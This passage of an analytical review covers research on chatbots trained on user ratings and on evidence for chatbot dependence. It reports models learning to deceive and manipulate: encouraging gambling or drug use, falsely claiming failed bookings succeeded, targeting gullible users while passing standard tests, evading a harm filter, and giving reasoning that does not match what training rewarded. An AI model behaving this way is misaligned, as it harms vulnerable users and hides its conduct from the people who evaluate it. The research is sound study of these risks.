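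Company records might answer some of these questions. PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 in an investigation into users' safety. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general are involved and lists engagement, retention and sycophancy among the subjects. The most useful records would be the A/B test results for the April 2025 update, especially if they show how often people in each group returned to ChatGPT once everyone was back on the same version.

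## Training on simulated users' feedback

Outsiders rarely see what training on users' reactions does to a commercial chatbot, and it would be unethical to find out by letting one learn to exploit real people. Researchers can instead have a second language model play the users, decide in advance what these users will reward, and observe what the chatbot learns.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings. Meta had already trained this small model to avoid harmful replies.

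| Setting | The user's situation | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or theft | Encouragement | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | Unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
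| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an ideology | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated roughly 128,000 opening situations. In one, a pharmacist who was spending much of her salary on lottery tickets considered selling medicine from work to buy more. The trained chatbot told her this would be more like a temporary loan than theft.

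In each round of training, the chatbot held a batch of new conversations, most of them one or two replies long. A language model then rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The reply's score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. For example, if the model gave a 60 per cent chance to a rating of 8 and a 40 per cent chance to a rating of 3, the reply scored 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.

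From every 160 conversations, the researchers kept the ten best, which they treated as having a thumbs up, and the ten worst, which they treated as having a thumbs down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. They repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. This is somewhat surprising, because the method can only strengthen replies that the chatbot already produces by chance, and the original model seldom behaved badly.

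The set-up made some of these behaviors easy to learn. In the booking setting, the tool always failed, and Williams and colleagues told the chatbot in its instructions that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one. In the therapy setting, they told the rating model explicitly that the user wanted approval for, say, overspending. They accept that parts of the experiment are unrealistic. They wanted to show that training on ratings can produce manipulation, not to estimate how often it does.

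### Two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues ran the therapy setting again with two kinds of user, because most people who ask for help with a gambling problem probably don't want encouragement to gamble. "Gameable" users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful habit, and the others rewarded it for trying to talk them out of it. The chatbot also received notes on each user, as if from earlier conversations. These described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

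Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. In an example from a version trained with 10 per cent gameable users, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether a small dose would get him through the week. The chatbot urged him to take the drug when the notes described him as dependent on its guidance, but suggested exercise or meditation when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

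A chatbot earns the highest ratings by treating the two groups differently. Suppose the 2% of users who are gameable rate encouragement 9 and discouragement 3, while the other 98% rate encouragement 2 and discouragement 8. A chatbot that discourages everyone averages 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.90. One that encourages only the gameable users averages 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02. The gain is small, but no user's rating falls.

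In another version, half the users were gameable, but nothing described them as gullible. The only clue was that they liked red while the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to exploit this clue faster than it had learned to exploit descriptions of gullibility, perhaps because calling a user gullible had made the original model more careful.

The problem also persisted when both groups began with identical messages, so that the chatbot could identify gameable users only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the other users, who didn't reward such behaviour.

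### Why average tests miss targeting

A chatbot that harmed every gameable user and nobody else would behave harmfully in only 2 per cent of conversations. A random sample of 100 users would contain no gameable ones about 13 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). Standard tests are even less likely to reveal the problem, because their questions don't include the personal details that set off the behaviour.

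Williams and colleagues gave their chatbots two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Even chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. The therapy chatbot trained with 2 per cent gameable users showed no difference.

A better test changes one fact about the user and keeps everything else the same. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* with 15 models acting as customer-service assistants. In one scenario, an airline customer chooses between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. The customer says money is extremely tight in one version of the message and says it isn't an issue in the other. They first recorded which option each model recommended, then secretly told it to promote the other.

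They measured how much more often the models used the customer's situation as a sales argument when given this instruction, and subtracted the increase for customers without the problem. Among nine open models, the difference was 10.4 percentage points for money worries and 6.7 for anxiety. They found no difference for customers who had nobody to talk to. Twelve of the 15 models exploited money worries or distress. The newest OpenAI model in the study, GPT-6.1-sol, almost never promoted the option.

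The goal in this experiment came from a business's instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that training on ratings leads to targeting. But the same comparison could show whether a chatbot trained on ratings had learned to target people, if testers varied the right fact about the user. They would probably think to vary loneliness or debt, but few would think to vary whether the user likes red.

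### Attempts to prevent the harm

Williams and colleagues mixed in data from ordinary safety training, up to three-quarters of the total. In the therapy setting this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter could stop the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter missed much of this behaviour, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

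The chatbot could learn to be harmful from the borderline conversations that remained after filtering, even where the filter recognised harm well, as in the therapy and politics settings. The filter worked better as a detector, at least for blatant cases, but it had to examine conversations like those used in training, and outside testers may not have access to these.

The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. In the restaurant owner's case, it wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs to "keep him coming back to therapy". Therapy conversations in the experiment consisted of a single reply, and training never rewarded a return visit. The explanation therefore can't accurately describe what training had rewarded, even though it seems to show that the chatbot had learned to create dependence.

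### When the system can change what people want

A chatbot that will receive further ratings can also change the person who gives them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this possibility mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts in steps. Each action changes the state of the world and earns a reward according to a fixed rule.

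In their version, the rule can change too. The symbol θ stands for everything about a person that affects how they judge an action, including their preferences, beliefs and mood. An action a can change both the state of the world, s, and the person:

(s, θ) → (s′, θ′)

R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in condition θ would give this step, so the same action can earn different rewards depending on the person's condition.

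Suppose the woman with the companion chatbot rates her evenings as follows, and one long chat is enough to change her preferences.

| | Brief chat | Long chat | No chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original preferences | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Preferences after a long chat | 1 | 10 | 5 |

At first she would rather chat briefly and go to sleep. Two brief chats on successive nights earn ratings of 6 + 6 = 12. Two long chats earn 3 + 10 = 13, because the first changes how she rates the second. A system that maximises the sum of her nightly ratings will therefore keep her up on both nights. Under her original preferences, the two long chats would earn only 3 + 3 = 6.

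The example shows what the system gains if a long chat changes her preferences. It assumes that a long chat does change them, and only evidence about people could support that assumption.

### The optimisation horizon

The optimisation horizon is the number of steps whose rewards the system takes into account. With a horizon of one night, the system chooses the brief chat, since 6 is more than 3. With a longer horizon, changing her preferences costs 3 points on the first night and gains 4 on each later night. Over H nights, it pays if

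4 × (H − 1) > 3

which is true from the second night onwards.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10, but once converted he rates exposure at 100. Compared with leaving him alone, the first exposure lowers the total by 110 points and each later one raises it by 90, so converting him gives a higher total from the third step. The researchers also prove a more general result for simple cases with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, the change produces more total reward over a long enough horizon.

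This may favour short horizons, which also leave less time for slow forms of influence, but a short horizon can hide the harm that influence does. A misleading headline gets a click but makes the reader less trusting later, so a system that considers only the next click will keep choosing clickbait. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this.

*Position* (2026), which calls for optimising language models for well-being, similarly argues that training chatbots on immediate preferences favours validation over longer-term outcomes, which are harder to measure. That is plausible, but training for the longer term isn't automatically safer. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could discourage flattery that users soon tire of, but it could also reward any lasting change in users that makes them easier to satisfy.

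The experiments have barely tested this. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and produced little more harm than it did with horizons of one or two steps. An incentive to change people has no effect if the training method can't find a way to do it, but better methods might find one.

### Eight definitions of alignment

If people's preferences can change, developers have to decide which preferences a system should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. The table applies them to the woman's two nights, assuming that her preferences wouldn't have changed without the chatbot.

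| What the system maximises | What it would choose for her | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Her ratings at the time | Long chats | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The whole period, judged by her final preferences | Long chats | Ignores any earlier objections |
| The whole period, judged by her initial preferences | Brief chats | Can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| The preferences she would have had without the system | Brief chats | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
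| Her ratings at the time, without altering how her preferences develop | Brief chats | Can leave the system little to do |
| The next rating only | Brief chats | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| One set of preferences designated as correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose it |
| The best result that no version of her finds worse than inaction | No chat | Often permits only inaction |

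The last definition, Carroll and colleagues' own, is the most cautious. Two nights without the chatbot score 10 under both her original and her changed preferences, and each alternative would score lower under at least one of them. Two brief chats would score 2 under her changed preferences. Under her original preferences, two long chats would score 6, and one brief and one long chat would score 9. The definition therefore permits only the two nights without the chatbot.

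Under four of the definitions, brief chats are the best choice, which seems right in this case. But some influence is welcome. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. She dislikes nudges to exercise but is glad of them once she has started. Many people would want an AI trainer to nudge her, but hardly anyone would want a system to convert Bob to conspiracy theories. The two examples have exactly the same numbers, so a rule that uses only those numbers must treat them alike.

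The strongest part of the researchers' argument is that a rule allowing influence risks permitting manipulation, while a rule forbidding it also rules out much of what teachers and therapists do. They show these weaknesses through examples but don't prove that every possible rule must fail. A better rule would probably need information that the ratings leave out, such as whether the system changed someone's mind by deceiving them.

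### From simulated users to real ones

Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated users couldn't have shown reinforcement of users' behaviour. In the therapy and politics settings, each interaction ended after the user rated one reply. The users' preferences came from written instructions and stayed fixed. The chatbot could affect how a user felt later only in the advice setting, where the researchers had arranged for the risky choice to turn out well. The researchers call its behaviour "feedback gaming" because the chatbot exploited flaws in users' ratings without changing the users more deeply.

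The experiment does show that if some people reward harmful advice and a chatbot can recognise them, training on their ratings can teach it to give them that advice. It remains unknown whether even 2 per cent of real users would reward such advice. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who judged their answers. That supports the claim that feedback can reward harmful behaviour, but it doesn't show lasting changes in the judges.

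No published study seems to have directly replicated the targeting result. The closest evidence from real ratings is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained versions of a Llama model on ratings that people had given chatbots in 2023. Two years later, 530 of those people returned and talked with several models without knowing which was which. The versions trained on ratings scored about half a point higher than the other models for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking, which includes acting like a friend and claiming shared experiences.

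Participants rated these versions 4 to 6 points out of 100 above the original model. With reply length and other traits held equal, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. If these relationships are causal, the increase in sycophancy would account for only about one point of the advantage, and more specific answers would account for about two. Real people do seem to prefer flattery, but much less strongly than the simulated users in the therapy experiment preferred encouragement.

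Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. On average, the simulated participants ranked the models in the same order as the real participants. But after holding their own conversations, the simulated participants picked the real person's favourite of four models only 32 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. The real participants' own ratings matched their stated favourite 69 per cent of the time. Targeting depends on differences between individuals, which these simulations captured poorly.

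Errors in the simulated feedback could also understate the danger. The simulated participants valued relationship-seeking less than real people did, so a chatbot trained on their ratings might learn less of it than one trained on real users' ratings.

### Longer simulated conversations

Newer studies train chatbots on longer conversations, but not necessarily for longer-term goals. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a chatbot trained through whole conversations with simulated users still learned tricks that raised its score, such as asking several questions at once. The reward for a conversation was the average score of the chatbot's replies, so the training didn't measure whether the conversation helped anyone later.

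Simulated users also tend to be stable by design. In *MIMESIS* (2026), the researchers stop training the simulated user before training the chatbot. The simulated user can react to what the chatbot writes, but its underlying model stays the same from one conversation to the next. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this field, counts persistent personalities as a step towards realism, but a study of reinforcement would also need users whose behaviour can change with experience.

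*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) comes closer to the commercial problem because it uses simulated engagement as a training reward. Its ethics statement acknowledges that others could use simulated rewards to optimise for addictive behaviour, and says the project aims for long-term satisfaction. Whether a simulator can distinguish addictive behaviour from long-term satisfaction depends on how its designers model people who keep returning to something they would rather give up.

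Researchers could make better use of simulation by building in a known amount of reinforcement. They might program half the simulated users to return sooner after praise and the other half to return only when they need help. They could then train a chatbot on return visits and see whether it learned to praise the first group more. Analysts could also use the simulated logs to test whether they can detect the known reinforcement.

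## The OpenAI and MIT trial and other month-long studies

Researchers have to follow real people for weeks to find out whether they change as they use a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 adults for 28 days. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and the participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it.

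The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three forms of interaction with three kinds of conversation. People typed to the ordinary chatbot, spoke to a version with a neutral, professional voice, or spoke to one with an engaging voice and instructions to be more responsive and expressive. They chose their own topics, received a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, or received a daily non-personal prompt, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

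Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Emotional dependence meant feeling distressed when separated from the chatbot and feeling a need for it. Problematic use meant excessive or compulsive use that harmed other parts of life.

### What random assignment changed

The clearest randomised result is about how long people talked. Software also classified the chatbot's messages, which gives a rough idea of how warm each version was.

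| Version | Minutes a day | Messages showing empathy | Messages validating the user's feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | 47% | 15% |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | 29% | 9% |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | 43% | 11% |

If warm replies reinforce conversation, people should have spent the most time with the text version, but they spent the least. Time is a poor way to compare text with speech, though, because hearing an answer takes longer than reading it. In the fairer comparison, between the two voice versions, people talked to the engaging voice, which showed more empathy, for about 36 seconds a day longer. But that voice also sounded happier and drew people into more small talk, so the extra time can't be attributed to empathy alone. A later British trial, which tested different levels of chatbot warmth, comes closer to isolating its effect.

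Average use was 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the required five, and it hardly changed over the four weeks. The total for the month was about two and a half hours, roughly what participants in the phone experiment spent on their apps in a single day. Since people were mostly doing what the researchers had asked, the lack of growth is only weak evidence against reinforcement.

By the end, people who used either voice scored slightly lower on the questionnaires for loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use than people who typed. The largest difference was in emotional dependence, with a coefficient of −0.11 for the engaging voice. People with personal prompts were slightly lonelier (0.03) but less dependent (−0.06) than people who chose their own topics.

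The main analysis adjusts for the time people spent, which the random assignment had itself changed, so these differences can't be read simply as effects of the assignment. People who talked for six minutes a day were typical of the engaging-voice group but unusually keen for the text group, and keener users tended to score higher for dependence. Comparing people at equal minutes therefore sets typical voice users against keen text users, which could make the voice look protective even if it had no effect. A safer analysis would compare everyone in each group, however long they talked.

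The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any attachment that formed in the first few days. The main analysis contains 16 tests (four comparisons between conditions for each of four outcomes), so one or two of the weaker results, such as the one for loneliness after personal prompts (p = 0.02), could easily be due to chance.

### Time spent and worse outcomes

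People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use. This does not show that longer use caused these outcomes. Fang and colleagues write in their abstract that use "correlated" with them, but one of their subheadings uses the causal word "impacts".

The researchers didn't assign people to talk for longer, so this part of the study is observational. Lonely people may seek more conversation, rather than more conversation making them lonely. The analysis adjusts for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but it can't account for events during the month, such as a sister moving away, that could make someone both talk more and finish lonelier. Questionnaires also measure loneliness imperfectly, so two people with the same starting score may not be equally lonely, and the lonelier one may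 both chat more and score higher a month later.

To test whether time spent with a chatbot causes harm, the researchers would have to assign how long people use it, for example five minutes a day for some and thirty for others.

Across all nine conditions, people became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. But every group had a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

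### Companions and word games

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano did include a group without a chatbot in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing New York Times word games such as Wordle. Participants earned a bonus for taking part on at least five days a week and sent in screenshots as proof.

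At the end, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health, or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. On days 7 and 14, the chatbot users reported a stronger wish for company and support, averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5 for the game players. By day 21 the difference had disappeared. Perhaps talking to a companion briefly reminded people of what they lacked. If so, a chatbot could increase its own use without reinforcement, by increasing people's need for company.

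Guingrich and Graziano had predicted that the chatbot would be no more habit-forming than the games. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 40 of 65 game players said they had continued their task for at least a few days, compared with 14 of 65 chatbot users. Twenty-six game players (40 per cent) were still playing, and six chatbot users (9 per cent) were still chatting. Among those who had continued at all, the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they continued (p = 0.26).

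Drop-out is unlikely to explain the gap. About 90 people started in the chatbot group and 93 in the games group, so 25 and 28 of them, respectively, are missing from the follow-up. Even if every missing chatbot user had carried on and every missing game player had stopped, Replika would only have matched the games, with 39 of 90 and 40 of 93 people continuing, or 43 per cent in each group.

The trial is therefore good evidence that three weeks of paid daily use doesn't get most people hooked on Replika. But word games are a demanding comparison, because they offer a new puzzle every day and some participants may already have been players. The result also doesn't separate habit from enjoyment, since people may have stopped using Replika because they found it dull. In an earlier study that Guingrich and Graziano describe, 118 people talked to an older chatbot, Mitsuku, seven times in three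 weeks and liked it less over time.

A more serious limitation is that the participants hadn't chosen a companion. People who install a companion app on their own probably want something from it that a typical survey participant doesn't, so whether participants kept using the app after the study is weak evidence about them. Guingrich and Graziano compared 31 more vulnerable chatbot users, who tended to be lonelier and have lower self-esteem, with the other 47. The two groups reported similar effects on their social lives, but the comparison didn't cover who kept using the app.

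Researchers could keep random assignment by recruiting people who are about to install a companion and asking a random half to wait a month. This would show how companions affect the people who want them, at least those willing to wait.

Longer follow-ups can also reveal problems that take time to develop. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) followed up with 114 of the 149 people in an earlier five-week trial. In that trial, people who used a chatbot daily for social and emotional conversations became more attached to it, but their reported dependence did not measurably rise. A year later, people who had expressed stronger motives of any kind for using AI tended to report more problematic use. Using AI to manage feelings accounted for more of this link than frequency of use did. However, Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only at the follow-up, so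 some people may already have had problematic use when they described their motives.

### A year on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied people who had chosen companions for themselves. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters and other personas, and 439 of them again about a year later. At the start, everyone had used the app for more than a month, and half for more than a year. Because this excluded people who lost interest within days, the study can't show how often trying a companion leads to lasting use.

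Zhang and colleagues measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they disclosed about themselves. Each measure predicted its own level a year later, with coefficients of 0.43 for intensity, 0.49 for companionship and 0.14 for self-disclosure. Early intensity also predicted later companionship use (0.32) and self-disclosure (0.28), and early companionship use predicted later intensity (0.40). They conclude that the dimensions of engagement "reinforce one another".

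The study uses "reinforcement" in a different sense from operant conditioning. It tested only whether some survey answers predicted others, and didn't measure any reward or what followed it. A shy man who loves talking to fictional characters would probably score high on all three measures in both years, even if none of the three influenced the others.

A change in the survey could also have produced some of the apparent reinforcement. In the first survey, people had to choose one main use from companionship, entertainment, productivity and curiosity. A year later, they rated each use separately. Someone who used the app for both fun and company might have chosen "entertainment" in the first survey. Their heavy use would then seem to predict a later turn to companionship, even though they had wanted company from the start.

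Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using the app, and Zhang and colleagues gave them zero on all three later measures. Because less intensive users were more likely to stop, this scoring alone would make early intensity predict those measures. The results were similar when the researchers left these people out, so the scoring can't be the whole explanation.

The study lost 63 per cent of its original participants, mostly because about 60 per cent of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the site where they had been recruited. Nearly everyone who could still be reached came back, but those who returned weren't a random selection. Each additional standard deviation of intensity at the start lowered the odds of returning by about 37 per cent, and each additional standard deviation of well-being lowered them by about 27 per cent.

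The heaviest users are therefore the most likely to be missing, and nobody knows what happened to them. The study would overstate how persistent heavy use is if most of them had quit the app, and understate it if they had become too absorbed in the app to answer surveys.

Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adjusts the results for it. The method is most convincing when it can use something that affects who returns but has no other connection to the outcome. The main candidate was the number of tasks a person had completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted returning. But people who complete hundreds of online surveys may also spend more time alone at a computer, so this measure might be related to chatbot use.

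The researchers also report that sustained use was associated with lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person. The association through in-person time is small, with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower for a person one standard deviation higher in later intensity of use. Which caused which is also uncertain, because the second survey measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being at the same time. Companions may have displaced friends, or people whose friends had moved away may have felt worse and turned to companions.

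### What a dependence score measures

The MIT and OpenAI trial and Suh and colleagues' follow-up both relied on questionnaires to detect unhealthy use. The questions in such questionnaires often come from research on other addictions. *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, a critique of the idea of ChatGPT addiction, identifies at least four scales meant to measure it, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review, notes that chatbot addiction is not an official diagnosis.

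A high score on the Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence Scale is hard to interpret. The scale's eight items, each rated from 1 to 7, cover problems such as trusting the chatbot too much, consulting it compulsively and finding it hard to function without it. A programmer who can't meet her deadlines without a chatbot might get the same score as a man who panics when his companion is offline. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some scales may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence.

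The scale also has no clinical cut-off, according to *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, so no score marks where a problem begins. Another study that used it, *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, cautions against assuming that a high score means addiction or harm.

Suh and colleagues adapted an 11-item scale of problematic ChatGPT use and dropped the items on feeling anxious without access and on failing to cut down. This was reasonable because another scale in the same survey covered both. But these are two of the clearest signs of addiction, so the score from the remaining items is weaker evidence of it. The original scale also covers turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety. This overlaps with using AI to manage feelings, so scores on the scale would probably correlate with that use even if neither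 led to the other.

A review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, applies stricter definitions. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) explains that attachment, in the psychological sense, involves more than liking something or using it often. People want to stay near an attachment figure, turn to it in distress, rely on it as a base for exploring the world and suffer when separated from it. Problematic use involves losing control, neglecting other priorities or continuing despite real harm. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance doesn't automatically meet either definition.

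Impram and Szabo reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies don't establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The review is limited because the records of its original search no longer exist and the reviewers don't claim to have found every relevant study. A lack of evidence also leaves open whether some people are addicted.

Month-long trials were probably too short to supply that evidence, because the World Health Organization's criteria for gaming disorder, the closest recognised diagnosis, typically require a pattern lasting 12 months. More fundamentally, a chatbot can reinforce a behaviour without causing addiction, just as a dictionary reinforces looking up words. A low addiction score is therefore not evidence that reinforcement is absent, and a high score doesn't show which consequence, if any, reinforced the behaviour.

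### Users who call themselves addicted

The best evidence on the other side comes from people who say they are addicted. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit communities. They identified three patterns: escaping into role-play, relying on a chatbot as a companion, and endlessly pursuing questions. They use "genie" to describe the ability to get exactly what one wants with almost no effort, which users seemed to find hard to resist.

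Shen and colleagues compared the accounts with six standard components of behavioural addiction. These include salience (an activity dominates a person's thoughts), tolerance (the person needs more of it for the same effect) and relapse. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports that some users had tried to quit and failed. These accounts are valuable because they describe a conflict between what people do and what they want to do, which can't be seen in logs of messages and minutes.

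The researchers' search method limits what the posts can show. They searched for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", and judged the relevance of results partly by whether they fitted existing definitions of behavioural addiction, so it is unsurprising that the posts contained its symptoms. People who use a chatbot heavily and happily were unlikely to appear in the sample, so it can't show how common addiction is or which features cause it. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the University of British Columbia's announcement of the study, suggests that chatbot design could be partly to blame. Many users do blame it, but testing the idea would require comparing them with people who used the same features without trouble.

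Psychiatrists Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, also propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, one that could interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. Their article is a viewpoint that draws on emerging clinical observations, so it offers a hypothesis more than a test of one.

Replika came closer to a test, though an unplanned one, when it removed erotic role-play from its app. Users on Reddit expressed grief, anger and distress, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens to withdrawal. But people can also grieve the loss of something they value without being addicted to it. Usage logs from the following weeks would be more informative, because researchers could check whether users kept trying to start the role-play after it stopped working, and for how long.

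The forum accounts and the trials are compatible if severe problems are rare. At the rate of 0.15 per cent that OpenAI estimated for possible heightened attachment, a trial of 981 people would include one or two such users, too few to change its averages much.

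## The UK trial of relationship-seeking AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial that was larger than the MIT and OpenAI trial and varied the chatbot's warmth more directly. The researchers gave people versions of one chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and sociable, and followed them for a month. They came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

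The researchers varied a behaviour they call relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had its own experiences and reveals more about itself as the conversations go on.

### Setting the dose with a steering vector

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation before choosing its next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one layer:

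steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets the dose. Suppose three of the ordinary numbers are 1.0, −0.5 and 2.0, and the matching entries in the vector are 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1. A dose of 0.5 changes the three numbers to 1.1, −0.3 and 1.95, and a dose of −0.5 to 0.9, −0.7 and 2.05. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the negative doses made the chatbot colder than usual.

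To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues used nearly 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm reply with a cold one to the same message. They left the model itself, Llama-3.1-70B, unchanged and adjusted only the vector. When they added the vector, training pushed this quantity up:

log [P(warm reply, steered) / P(warm reply, ordinary)] − log [P(cold reply, steered) / P(cold reply, ordinary)]

If adding the vector doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cold one, the quantity is log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39. When the researchers subtracted the vector, training pushed this quantity down, so one vector could make the chatbot either warmer or colder.

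Developers usually make a chatbot warmer by writing instructions for it, but a user can undo these by asking for something else. The researchers tested this with simulated requests, such as asking the chatbot to act more like a tool. Requests to be less friendly lowered the scores of models given only written instructions by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while the scores of steered models changed by less than 0.25 points. This matters in a trial because participants who can change a chatbot's assigned manner are in effect choosing their own treatment. However, the researchers ran this test at doses of −1.5 and 1.5, which are stronger than any in the trial, so participants may have found the milder versions easier to change.

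Scores on sycophancy tests also rose, from 36.9 per cent at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at 1.5, so the warm chatbots were probably more flattering too, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth and flattery. Other work suggests that steering vectors can be less specific than their names imply. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026), vectors built for Kantian and for utilitarian ethics changed a model's scores on both frameworks in nearly the same way, although written instructions could separate the two. The relationship-seeking vector did have its intended effect in a preliminary study, where 297 people found the chatbot steadily more sociable as the dose rose, and no less coherent.

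### Who talked to what

In the main study, 2,028 British adults signed up and 1,996 had at least one conversation. They were paid to talk with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 finished. Drop-out rates did not differ noticeably between the groups.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five doses and to discuss either emotional and personal matters, such as health and relationships, or British policy debates. They also randomly gave half the participants a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the other half one that started afresh each day. In a second study, 1,506 people had a single session, and 1,303 of them answered another survey about a month later.

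Most of the published comparisons are between the two positive doses ("warm") and the two negative ones ("cold"). They leave out the unsteered chatbot because users could change its manner as easily as that of a chatbot with written instructions. The trial's headline figures therefore show how a warm chatbot differs from a deliberately cold one. The difference between a warm chatbot and an ordinary one would probably be smaller.

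### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a person can keep wanting something that gives less and less pleasure. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same separation in chatbot users. They measured liking by asking people after every conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was a weekly rating of the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

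| Rating from 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold | Change in the gap over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable the chatbot was | +7.4 | Shrank |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change |
| Sadness that the conversations had finished | +6.0 | Grew |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Shrank |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | No clear change |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared only at the end |

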